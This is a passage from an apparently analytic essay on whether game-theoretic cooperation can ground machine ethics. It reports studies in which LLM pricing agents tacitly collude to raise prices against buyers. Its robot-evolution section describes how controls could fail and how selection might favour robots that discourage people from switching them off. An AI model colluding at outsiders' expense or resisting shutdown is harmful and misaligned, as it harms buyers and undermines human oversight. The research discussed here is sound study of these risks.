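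Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. They ran the simulation once with groups of 4 and once with groups of 64. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare was low.

Group size matters partly because free riding gains a player more in a larger group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/*n* points in a group of *n*, so keeping the point gains half a point in a group of 4 and 0.97 points in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, so they can't retaliate against a particular defector the way tit for tat does.

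The collective risk game is the better test for a trap, because the good outcome is an equilibrium even in a single round. When exactly half the group contributes, contributors get 2 points and the others get 3. A contributor who stops triggers the disaster and drops to 1 point, so nobody gains by changing alone. When nobody contributes, everyone gets 1 point, and a lone contributor would get nothing. To leave this bad equilibrium, two players must change together in a group of 4, and 32 must do so in a group of 64.

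This is the same difficulty that kept hare hunters from switching to stag. Users in the simulation could choose only among three models and two attitudes, and the language models wrote no new strategies during it. The low welfare is therefore evidence of an inferior equilibrium among those options, but it does not show whether a model that kept revising its strategy would escape it.

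## Whether success at cooperation is a measure of moral rightness

Willis and colleagues knew the best possible result of each game they studied, such as 40 points per player in the public goods game. These results are measured only in the players' points. A rule could achieve the best result and still be wrong, for instance because it harms people outside the game or gives no weight to anyone who has nothing to offer the players.

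### When two sellers cooperate

Suppose two shops sell the same product and each can keep its price high or cut it. Their profits follow the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a high price counting as cooperation. The buyers' column shows what they lose compared with a market where both shops cut prices:

| | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
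| Both cut prices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The sellers gain 4 points between them by cooperating, and the buyers lose 6. The other 2 points are lost because some people won't buy at the higher price.

Tit for tat works equally well for the shops. If each answers a price cut with a price cut and *w* is at least 2/3, high prices are an equilibrium. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms never discuss it. It is also an equilibrium for both shops to always cut prices. They score lower that way, but their customers would choose that outcome.

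Programs can learn to collude without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous period's prices and started with no knowledge of the market. With two sellers, profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how the programs learned and experimented. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

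High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profits in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that had no memory, or that maximized only immediate profit, priced close to the competitive level. The others had learned to retaliate and then forgive, much as Axelrod advises, and their customers paid more as a result.

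These programs learned slowly, typically needing about 850,000 periods to settle. Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about colluding. They ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. The prompt containing a warning against undermining profitability led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. The other prompt contained a note that a lower price usually sells more.

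Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set higher prices. They report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model. In a related result, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing quantities of several products divided the market between them.

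Collusion is less reliable when sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents running mainly on the model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and "short-sighted" ones over a short period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
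| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Adding a third seller left buyers worse off, and collusion largely disappeared only with five sellers. Using models of different sizes hardly helped buyers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

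Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how a firm uses them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended near the competitive price. Language models that saw all past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the probabilities of charging each price, moved towards competition.

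*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two firms competed locally, profit margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did.

The obvious reply is to count the buyers as players. High prices then don't benefit everyone, so they fail Leben's test for a universal Pareto improvement. Maximin also favours competition, where the lowest payoff is 0 instead of −6. This reply works if the designer writes down all the payoffs and applies a principle to them, but not if the designer relies on selection among sellers, because a seller's strategy then spreads according to the seller's profit, whatever happens to the buyers.

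Giving the buyers moves of their own may not be enough. Suppose 60 buyers each lose 0.1 points, and a single complaint would restore competition, but whoever files it would lose 0.2 points. The complaint would save the buyers 6 points in total, but no buyer gains by filing it, because it would save that buyer only 0.1 points. The buyers face a cooperation problem too, which is one reason societies have competition authorities.

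Researchers could test the reply by letting buyers switch, complain or organise in these simulated markets and recording whether prices fall. They should report the buyers' losses alongside the sellers' profits. The results would show which arrangements protect outsiders, but someone would still have to decide which outsiders to include.

### Those who cannot return a favour

Buyers can respond to bad treatment by taking their money elsewhere, but a cow or a person who will be born in 2150 cannot reward people who help them or punish those who don't. A person with a very severe disability may also be unable to do so. If moral rules exist because they benefit everyone who follows them, it is unclear why they should protect anyone in this position.

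A standard objection to theories that derive morality from a contract for mutual advantage is that they exclude those who cannot contribute to that advantage. Gauthier accepts this consequence in *Morals by Agreement*, where he places animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities outside such a morality. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that justice needs a different foundation to cover such cases.

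One reply is that help doesn't have to come back from the person who received it. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, explains how this "indirect reciprocity" works. When one player helps another, the donor loses *c* points and the recipient gains *b*, and the two are unlikely to meet again. Each player has a public score that rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Players help only those with a high enough score.

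In a simplified version with only good and bad scores, Sigmund shows that altruism can become established only if

*q* > *c*/*b*,

where *q* is the probability that a player knows the other's score. If helping costs 1 point and brings the recipient 5, players must know each other's scores more than a fifth of the time. They also need enough encounters for a reputation to matter.

You might therefore help a disabled neighbour because other people will see it and be readier to help you. Sigmund's models contain no players who can never help, but his scoring rules suggest what would happen to them. When scores can be any whole number, everyone starts at 0, and in cooperative populations most players help anyone with a score of at least 0 or −1. Someone who never has a chance to help also never refuses, so they stay at 0 and keep receiving help. But in one version where scores are only good or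 bad, a player has a good score only after helping in the previous round, so the same person would have a bad score from the second round on.

The result depends on whether the scoring rule distinguishes between people who can't help and people who won't, and on whose treatment the onlookers care about. If nobody thinks less of a farmer who mistreats his cows, reputation gives him no reason to stop.

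Another reply is trusteeship, in which someone who can bargain acts for someone who can't. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses the idea for animals in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose you and a neighbour earn 3 points each by cooperating, and you lose 1 point each time you help her disabled son. If she cooperates with you only when you help him, you end up with 2 points by helping, but only 1 by refusing, because you and she both defect.

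This protects people whom somebody powerful cares about. An orphan or a stray dog may have no such person, and people in 2150 can't choose their trustees. A society can appoint trustees for them, but the wards have nothing that the trustees could withhold in bargaining, so this works only if the other parties already think that the wards matter.

Rawls's original position seems to offer more, since people behind the veil don't know who they will be. Rawls mostly considered people able to cooperate throughout their lives and left severe disability for later. Leben is more inclusive, saying in his interview with Carroll that people behind the veil don't know whether they will have a disability. Cars that followed his theory would also favour a baby over an adult in a collision, because the baby is more vulnerable. Animals are harder to include, because he starts from goods that all human beings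 value. Yet he says that under any plausible moral theory he should give up meat if he could live a happy, healthy life without it.

The original position can protect dependent people only if you might turn out to be one of them. Leben defends maximin on the grounds that it produces cooperation, but that doesn't explain why the people you might turn out to be should include those who can't cooperate.

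A small example makes the difficulty more precise. One person has 10 points and another, who can never return a favour, has 1. Helping costs the first person 1 point and gives the second 5:

| | Helper | Dependent person | Lowest total | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Help | 9 | 6 | 6 | −1 |

Maximin requires helping the dependent person if it compares what people end up with, but favours not helping if it compares their gains relative to the equilibrium, where nobody helps. Only the version that compares gains leads to cooperation in every game, so Leben needs a reason other than cooperation to prefer the version that protects the dependent person.

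A simulation could test the reply that reputation rewards helping those who cannot reciprocate by adding players who always need help and can never give it. If players kept helping them under scoring rules that evolved in the simulation, indirect reciprocity would cover more cases than critics suppose. If the help survived only when researchers exempted these players by hand, the protection would come from the researchers' choice. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether beings that cannot reciprocate, such as cows, ought to count morally.

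### From winning to being right

Even a rule that took everyone into account wouldn't be right just because it won. Tit for two tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament but did much worse in the second. If winning made a rule right, tit for two tats would have become wrong because other people submitted different programs. Similarly, shortening the games can make defection score better than cooperation against tit for tat, but that hardly makes defection more moral.

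A rule's evolutionary success shows only that it spread. To conclude that we should follow it, we also need a premise about what is worth achieving. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss accuses Hall of "confusing description and prescription" and of neither clearly defining nor justifying the goal his ethics assumes.

Supporters of the bottom-up approach can make the more modest claim that it is reasonable to require a moral rule to survive, since a rule that collapses whenever a few people cheat won't protect anyone for long. This requirement counts against unconditional cooperation in a population with many cheats, but many other rules meet it, including the senior trader's unequal arrangement with the junior and the shops' high prices.

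Leben tries to connect success at cooperation to moral rightness through shared goals. He tells Carroll that moral facts are real in the same way as the fact that smoking is bad for your health. Such facts depend on goals. If you want to be healthy, you should exercise, and if you share the goals that morality serves, you should follow the rules that achieve them. He borrows the idea of morality as a set of "if-then" statements from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Without shared goals, he says, we can't call one state of the world better than another.

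This avoids deriving a duty directly from evolution, but it makes the choice of goal crucial. "If you both want higher profits, punish price cuts" is also a true conditional, and two colluding shops share that goal. Leben also says that people who follow utilitarian or contract-based rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will make more money, or have more children if that is what we measure. But someone who doesn't want children has no reason to care about having more, even if evolution selected for it.

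Leben would answer that morality rests on goals that everyone has, because people need life, health and opportunity whatever else they want. But if two patients need the last dose of a medicine, their interests conflict even though they have the same kind of goal, because each wants their own survival. The veil of ignorance removes the conflict by hiding which patient you are. Someone who already has the medicine can still ask why they should reason as if they didn't know they had it.

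Leben partly accepts this. He says a person can know what is right and refuse to do it, just as a smoker can know that smoking is harmful and carry on. His conditional can therefore state what morality requires without giving everyone a motive to comply. This position is consistent, but it now depends mostly on the shared goals, and a rule's success matters only as evidence that the rule serves them.

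Carroll agrees that moral claims depend on human goals but gives moral intuitions a larger role. He thinks we should adjust our principles and intuitions to fit each other, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A theory that sharply conflicts with our intuitions may be wrong. Leben gives intuitions almost no weight as evidence, so he can't appeal to the feeling that a result is monstrous. This makes it difficult for him to say what would count against his choice of goal.

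Surveys could test whether people in different societies put life, health and opportunity ahead of their other aims. Carroll suspects that some religious believers would not. Curry's evidence that people widely approve of cooperation is relevant but doesn't answer this question, because people can approve of cooperation and still rank other things above it. If most people shared Leben's ranking, his conditional would apply to them, but that wouldn't show that those who disagreed were mistaken.

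### Dilemmas that happen only once

A rule that works in repeated games may also give no guidance in a crash. Tit for tat copies a partner's last move, but the strangers on a trolley track haven't made a move, and the driver may never meet them again.

A tournament may not even show which principle a successful program follows. If its partner cooperates, a program will cooperate whether it copies the partner, maximises the total payoff or applies maximin. In a collision, though, maximin may protect the person at greatest risk, maximising the total may save more lives, and copying gives no answer. Leben suggests to Carroll that most moral theories may agree in 99 per cent of cases, so a program could behave perfectly in all of those and still be unpredictable in the rest.

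The best reply is that each crash happens once but people choose a policy for many crashes. Suppose a car can either hit three pedestrians or hit a wall and kill its only passenger. In such an accident, you are equally likely to be any of the four people, and your own car's setting matters only when you are its passenger:

| Your car's setting | Everyone else's setting | Your chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
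| Save the passenger | Save the pedestrians | 0% |
| Save the pedestrians | Save the pedestrians | 25% |
| Save the passenger | Save the passenger | 75% |
| Save the pedestrians | Save the passenger | 100% |

The choice between cars that save their passengers and cars that save pedestrians is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone is safer if all cars save the pedestrians, but each buyer is safer with a car that saves its passenger. A theory of cooperation can therefore recommend a policy even when every option harms somebody.

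Repeated play doesn't enforce that policy well, though, because people who are killed can't retaliate in the next round. Cars could instead inspect each other's settings, as Danielson's programs did, and spare only pedestrians whose own cars would spare others. That might make cooperation advantageous, but it could also lead a car to run over three children because they don't own cars.

Human judgements offer some evidence about how evolved rules carry over. Leben explains in the interview that most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one but wouldn't push a large man in front of it to save the five, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same. If our moral judgements did evolve to support cooperation, they depend here on more than the number of deaths. Perhaps people willing to push others make dangerous partners. Leben finds the difference inconsistent, while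 Carroll doesn't think it is irrational.

For machines, the evidence is thinner. In *Pedagogical Games*, some training on public goods games reduced harmful actions elsewhere, but learning to avoid harm is different from learning whom to harm when harm is unavoidable. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different repeated games, give them all the same new crash dilemmas in several wordings, and compare their answers with those of an untrained copy. If the trained copies all gave the same answers and the untrained copy answered differently, the trained copies would probably have learned a common rule from the games. Researchers would still have to decide whether that rule was a good one.

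## What designers can do about it

The simplest remedy for a search that has stopped at an inferior rule is to run it again, since it may do better from another starting point. About a quarter of Axelrod's runs with 70-letter strings produced strategies substantially better than tit for tat. If each run succeeds with probability 1/4, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all fail is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 24 per cent for five runs and 4 per cent for eleven.

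Restarting a search that is stuck on a good-enough rule helps only if the score ranks the better rule higher. If designers score pricing programs by profit, eleven searches are more likely than one to find the prices that hurt buyers most.

Restarts can also reveal that a better equilibrium exists. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a quarter of the possible starting shares lead to stag hunting, so eleven random starts will probably include one that does. But this works only before deployment, because nobody can restart a real population of hare hunters. Even if the hunters know that stags are better, three quarters of them still have to switch together.

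### Keeping different strategies in the search

If reaching a better rule means passing through worse ones, most restarts may fail at the same place. For example, when one of Axelrod's strings defected first, selection usually removed it before a second mutation could make it apologise as well. A designer can protect such strings by making them compete only with their own kind. If the computer always keeps the best string that cooperates first and the best string that defects first, both kinds survive long enough to improve.

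Novelty search, developed by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, goes further by evolving programs without rewarding progress towards a goal. The computer keeps the programs whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier programs, and the designer checks afterwards whether any of them scores well.

For example, when the program plays the wary partner, a search guided by the score stays at ten defections and 10 points, because a single cooperation lowers the total. Novelty search accepts that change because no earlier list contained a cooperation. Adding a second cooperation in a neighbouring round then usually raises the score to 12.

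A designer who uses novelty search has to decide what counts as different. If the computer compares only the partner's moves, it discards a list with a single cooperation, because the partner still defects ten times. Searching for novelty alone is also practical only when there are few interesting behaviours. The ten-move game has 1,024 possible lists of moves, but a strategy that remembers three rounds has 2⁶⁴ possible sets of replies.

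### Signals and choice of partners

Players who are already making their best replies to each other need a way to change strategies together, and a signal before play can provide one. A wider search for strategies doesn't help them, because no player gains by changing alone.

Suppose everyone hunts hare, and a few newcomers start sending a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who sends it and hare with everyone else. Everyone earns 3 points when paired with a native, but the newcomers earn 4 from each other. This strategy, which game theorists call a secret handshake, can therefore spread from very small numbers, without first being adopted by three quarters of the population.

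Skyrms (2013), in *Natural Social Contracts*, considers a stag hunt where a stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, so that two thirds of the starting points normally lead to everyone hunting hare. Adding two signals that don't affect the payoffs reverses the proportions, so that two thirds lead to stag hunting. In the cake game with three possible demands, three signals raise the share of starting points that lead to equal division from 62 to about 98 per cent. The signals may carry no information once everyone hunts stag, but Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, argues that the information they carried along the way explains the change.

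Whether a handshake lasts depends on what a faker can earn by sending the signal and then not cooperating. With the payoffs used so far:

| Game | Honest signaller meets another | Faker meets an honest signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 3 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated at *w* = 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Players gain from faking a signal only in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how players who use a signal as a handshake bring cooperation to that game, fakers exploit them, and players who defect without signalling return the population to its original state. Making signals reduce the sender's payoff doesn't solve this problem. The simulations in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) produce nearly complete cooperation in the stag hunt, but defection remains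 more common than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The repeated dilemma behaves differently because repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt*. The honest signallers in the last row play tit for tat with each other and defect against everyone else, so a faker gains once and then faces retaliation.

Even in a stag hunt, newcomers need a signal that the existing players don't already send. *Observations on Cooperation* notes that defection can survive free signals if the existing players send all of them some of the time, because newcomers then can't recognise each other. Fakers can also become common by chance, and honest signallers do worse than hare hunters once fakers make up more than a quarter of those who send the signal.

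Letting players choose their partners works similarly. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, players return more often to partners with whom they earned more, and stag hunters learn to meet each other. If partnerships change quickly and players only occasionally imitate the most successful member of the group, everyone ends up hunting stag. If strategies change faster than partnerships, hare hunting usually takes over. Partner choice is less useful when players divide a cake, because greedy players seek out modest ones, and Skyrms finds no clear advantage for equal division.

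A designer whose machines are stuck in an inferior equilibrium could give them an unused signal and let them change partners often. The same measures would also help two shops agree on high prices.

### Checking every rule

If a set of rules is small enough, designers can check each one instead of searching. Ohtsuki and Iwasa did this for rules about reputation and later explained the result in *The leading eight* (2006).

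As in Sigmund's models of indirect reciprocity, a donor can pay *c* to give a recipient *b*, but here everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. A norm consists of two rules:

- The assessment rule gives the donor's new reputation. It depends on the donor's old reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped. These make eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules.
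- The action rule specifies whether to help, given the two players' reputations. These make four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules.

Together they give 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, set out the procedure for a later search of the same type:

1. Assume that everyone follows the norm but sometimes makes mistakes, and calculate how many players have each reputation in the long run.
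2. Calculate how often donors help, and reject the norm if cooperation is not nearly complete.
3. Calculate what a rare player with a different action rule would earn. Keep the norm only if every such player earns less than the others.

Eight norms survived in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's case. One of them is consistent standing:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after doing it | Reputation after doing the opposite |
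|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Help | Good | Bad |

Under all eight norms, a player who refuses to help someone good becomes bad. The next good donor can refuse to help that player without losing their own reputation, and the player becomes good again by helping someone good. The norms differ only in whether three actions count as good or bad: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help a bad recipient. Two possible values for each action give eight norms.

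Ohtsuki and Iwasa say the keys to success are being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. This is very close to Axelrod's advice, though it comes from a different game and an exhaustive check instead of a tournament. The similarity gives some support to the idea that one kind of rule is best for cooperation, even if no single rule is. Learning programs can sustain these norms too, if they give enough weight to later rounds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) shows that if everyone sees every action and errors are extremely rare, all eight norms are stable exactly when the weight learners put on the future is greater than *c*/*b*. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient, that weight must be greater than 1/5.

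Checking every possible norm quickly becomes impossible as the rules get more complicated. With three reputations instead of two, Murase and colleagues had to check about 33 billion norms on a supercomputer. By their formula, four reputations would give about 5 × 10²² norms. The three-reputation check found 2,067,861 norms that were stable and cooperative at every ratio of benefit to cost they tested, from 1.1 to 10, so it did not narrow the choice to one norm.

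The result also depends on everyone agreeing about reputations. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, let players form their own opinions and misread 5 per cent of the actions they saw. If you wrongly think somebody is bad and refuse to help them, everyone else sees you refuse a good person and thinks worse of you. The disagreement can then spread.

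Hilbe and colleagues had each of the eight norms compete with unconditional cooperation and constant defection in a population of 50. Four accounted for less than 1 per cent of the time. Under those four, bad players gain a good reputation by refusing to help each other, so defectors look better as they become more common. A fifth norm accounted for half the time, but its followers considered everyone bad and never helped. Consistent standing did best, prevailing 89 per cent of the time. Even when it was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

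*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) calls for a study of all 256 assessment rules under private opinions, since a norm that failed the original check might do better there. That check also left out norms with finer grades than good and bad. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that such norms favour the evolution of cooperation. Checking every rule therefore keeps a search from getting stuck at one that is merely good enough, but only within the rules and conditions the designer chose. It also shows which norms would last if everyone followed them, but not how to get a population of defectors to adopt one.

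### Goals and limits that designers choose

Unlike these remedies, hybrid design changes what counts as success, by combining learning with moral goals or limits. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue for it in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They want machines to learn how to respond to particular situations, while explicit principles guide and correct that learning. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they consider ethical theories on their own "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They also warn that an agent whose moral abilities evolved in a virtual world may not do well in the physical one.

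In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place existing methods on a scale from fixed rules to pure learning and find most near the two ends. One weakness they list for pure learning is that agents in social dilemmas may learn inefficient norms. They recommend methods from the middle of the scale, such as adding a moral reward, limiting what a learner may do, or giving a language model written principles.

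A moral reward can make an inferior equilibrium less attractive. In the example of the two shops, each earns 3 points by keeping prices high, while their buyers lose 6 in total. The designer could subtract half of the buyers' loss, multiplied by a weight *v*, from each pricing program's reward. Each program then receives 3 − 3*v* when both keep prices high, compared with 1 when both cut them. If *v* is greater than 2/3, the programs no longer gain by colluding.

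Limits remove strategies from the search. All the strategies that substantially outscored tit for tat in Axelrod's experiment defected on the first move, so a ban on unprovoked defection would have excluded them all. That may suit a designer who wants reciprocity. But a limit can also keep a program from reaching a better strategy. If the program with the wary partner is forbidden to cooperate with someone who has just defected, it cannot earn its partner's trust and stays at 10 points instead of reaching 24.

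Hybrid design seems to give up the main attraction of the bottom-up approach, which was that nobody had to choose a moral theory. Somebody has to decide that buyers count, and that *v* should be 1 rather than 0.1. Tennant and colleagues leave the choice of values outside their paper and say that a system's user can supply them, but a user who owns one of the shops may well set *v* to zero.

Designers can answer that they need only a few shared judgements. Maximin and maximising the total conflict in many cases, but both rank low prices above collusion in this example. People can therefore agree on a limit while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who avoided disputes about general ethics by basing his design for military robots on the international rules of war.

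This answer is convincing for machines with narrow jobs and familiar risks. It is much weaker for a car that must choose between one very vulnerable person and several less vulnerable ones, because the theories disagree about such cases. Sometimes engineers can avoid the choice. According to the same review, lifts face no trolley problems because their enclosed shafts keep people out of the way. Keeping robots apart from people, or having a human control the robots, can be safer than improving their ethics.

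### Testing a finished rule

Whatever method produces a rule, designers should test it in ways that the method did not already reward. Much of the research in this field suggests such tests, but no single author proposes the following set.

Once a rule is fixed, a designer can first test it by training a program solely to score points against it. If that program scores higher against the rule than the rule does against itself, the rule is not an equilibrium. The designer should also add harmless variants of the rule before introducing the program, to test for the kind of indirect invasion that undermines tit for tat. But a rule that resists invasion isn't necessarily good, since constant defection passes these tests easily.

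Designers need to test separately how a norm handles errors. Murase and colleagues accepted only norms under which defections fall in proportion to errors, so that cutting errors to a tenth cuts defections to about a tenth. They rejected norms under which defections fall more slowly, for instance with the square root of the error rate. Tit for tat would fail this test too, because making errors rarer doesn't reduce its defections over a long game.

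A rule may depend on the weaknesses of the partners it trained with, so it needs testing with new ones. A designer can hold some partners back until the end and ask outsiders to write others after reading the rule. Axelrod did something similar when he published his analysis of the first tournament before the second.

The designer should then test the rule in a different game. In Chicken, where mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator gets 1, tit for tat earns a total of 1 point against a constant defector, because it retaliates from the second round on. A player who always cooperates expects 10 points against the same opponent at *w* = 0.9. A robot that can't tell Chicken from the prisoner's dilemma could do a lot of damage by retaliating.

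Harm to outsiders won't show up in any of these scores, so the designer has to record it separately, including harm to people and animals who can't respond. No calculation determines how much harm is acceptable, but the designer should notice when a rule does well only by causing it.

Designers can test the method that found the rule on a small game whose best result is known. For example, a strategy that remembers one round needs an opening move and a reply to each of four possible outcomes, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 such strategies. A computer can play all 528 pairings, including each strategy against itself. At *w* = 0.9, the most that two copies of the same strategy can earn is 30 points each. The designer can run the search many times and count how often it produces a population that earns 30. If the search often fails with 32 strategies, designers should not trust it with billions.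 Even if it usually succeeds, it will probably succeed less often in larger games, which have more places to get stuck.

### Robots that keep evolving

These tests lose much of their value if the machine keeps changing after it passes. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider robots that could reproduce in the physical world. A computer would mix or mutate the digital specifications of successful robots, and 3D printers and robot arms would build the offspring. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots. They expected the first such systems within a decade.

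Eiben and colleagues distinguish three dangers. Robots could multiply until they use up space, energy or materials. They could become good at a task in harmful ways, for example by dismantling houses for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Or they could become so capable that they arrange people's lives, even without injuring anyone. Like the colluding shops, the robots cutting up tyres would be selected for success at their task, regardless of the harm to others. Eiben and colleagues point out that robots would not need human-level intelligence to cause harm, because large numbers and teamwork could be enough.

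They propose three kinds of control, and explain how each might fail:

| Control | How it works | How it could fail | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reproduction | Only a few centres can build robots, limit their numbers and shut production down | Robots find another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues think very unlikely | Make robots depend on an ingredient that people control |
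| Prediction | Simulations and detailed monitoring warn of harmful developments | Robots stop sharing data, or their behaviour is too complex to predict | Install a data recorder in every robot |
| Built-in values | Designers give robots goals that are safe for people | Mutation changes the goals | Check every new robot before release |

An off switch also depends on people being willing to use it. Operators might become fond of robots with big eyes or appealing sounds and hesitate to switch them off, so those robots might survive more often. The robots would not have to plan this, since selection would favour any feature that discouraged people from using the switch. Some people might also come to see evolving robots as a form of life and have moral objections to shutting them down.

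Central reproduction seems the most useful of the three controls because it makes the other checks possible. Staff can inspect a specification before anyone builds the robot and destroy the robot if it fails a safety test. But screening needs to be very good. Suppose a centre produces 20 robots a day, 5 per cent of them are dangerous, and screening catches 99 per cent of those. On average, one dangerous robot will still get out every 100 days. If its offspring are harder to detect, the rate will rise. Eiben and colleagues therefore compare control to an arms race, in which people have to keep adjusting their safeguards.

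They also want somebody to be responsible throughout. The process should follow human interests, and at least one person should understand how it works and what it means morally. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution that well.

### When to stop searching

Further search always costs something, so even a careful designer has to settle for a rule at some point. A rough calculation can help. Another run is worthwhile if

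chance of finding a better rule × gain per use × number of uses > cost of the run.

Suppose a designer thinks there is an even chance that a better rule exists, and that each run has a 1 in 4 chance of finding it if it does. The first run then has a 1 in 8 chance of success. After eleven failures, the probability that the better rule exists has dropped to about 4 per cent, and the twelfth run has only about a 1 in 100 chance of success. If a run costs £1,000 and the better rule would save a penny per use, the first run is worthwhile if machines will apply the rule more than 800,000 times. The twelfth is worthwhile only above about 10 million uses.

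A satisficer's standard should therefore rise with the number of uses and the harm that a poor rule can do. A merely adequate rule may be fine for robots that take turns at a warehouse door, but the same quality of search would be hard to defend for software in millions of cars. These estimates are uncertain. Designers can use the small game with 32 strategies to roughly estimate the search's success rate, but they still have to put a value on the harm, and the penny in this example is only an assumption.

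The calculation also assumes that the designer can replace the rule later without any loss, which may be false once others have adapted to it. Pedestrians who have learned when cars stop will be in danger if the cars begin to follow a different rule, even one that would be safer once everyone was used to it. In the stag hunt, too, players benefit from the better rule only once most of them have switched to it.

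A small trial can make a better rule look worse than the existing one. If 5 per cent of the population tries hunting stag and meets everyone at random, those players average only 0.2 points, compared with 3 for hare hunters. If they meet only each other, they earn 4. Before rejecting a rule that depends on coordination, designers should therefore test it in a closed group.

When machines from many companies have to work together, the time to search longer for a better rule is before the first of them goes on sale, because switching later would require the companies to change together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, but the government had spent years preparing and could order everyone to change at once. A manufacturer can update all its own cars together, but it can't update its competitors' cars.
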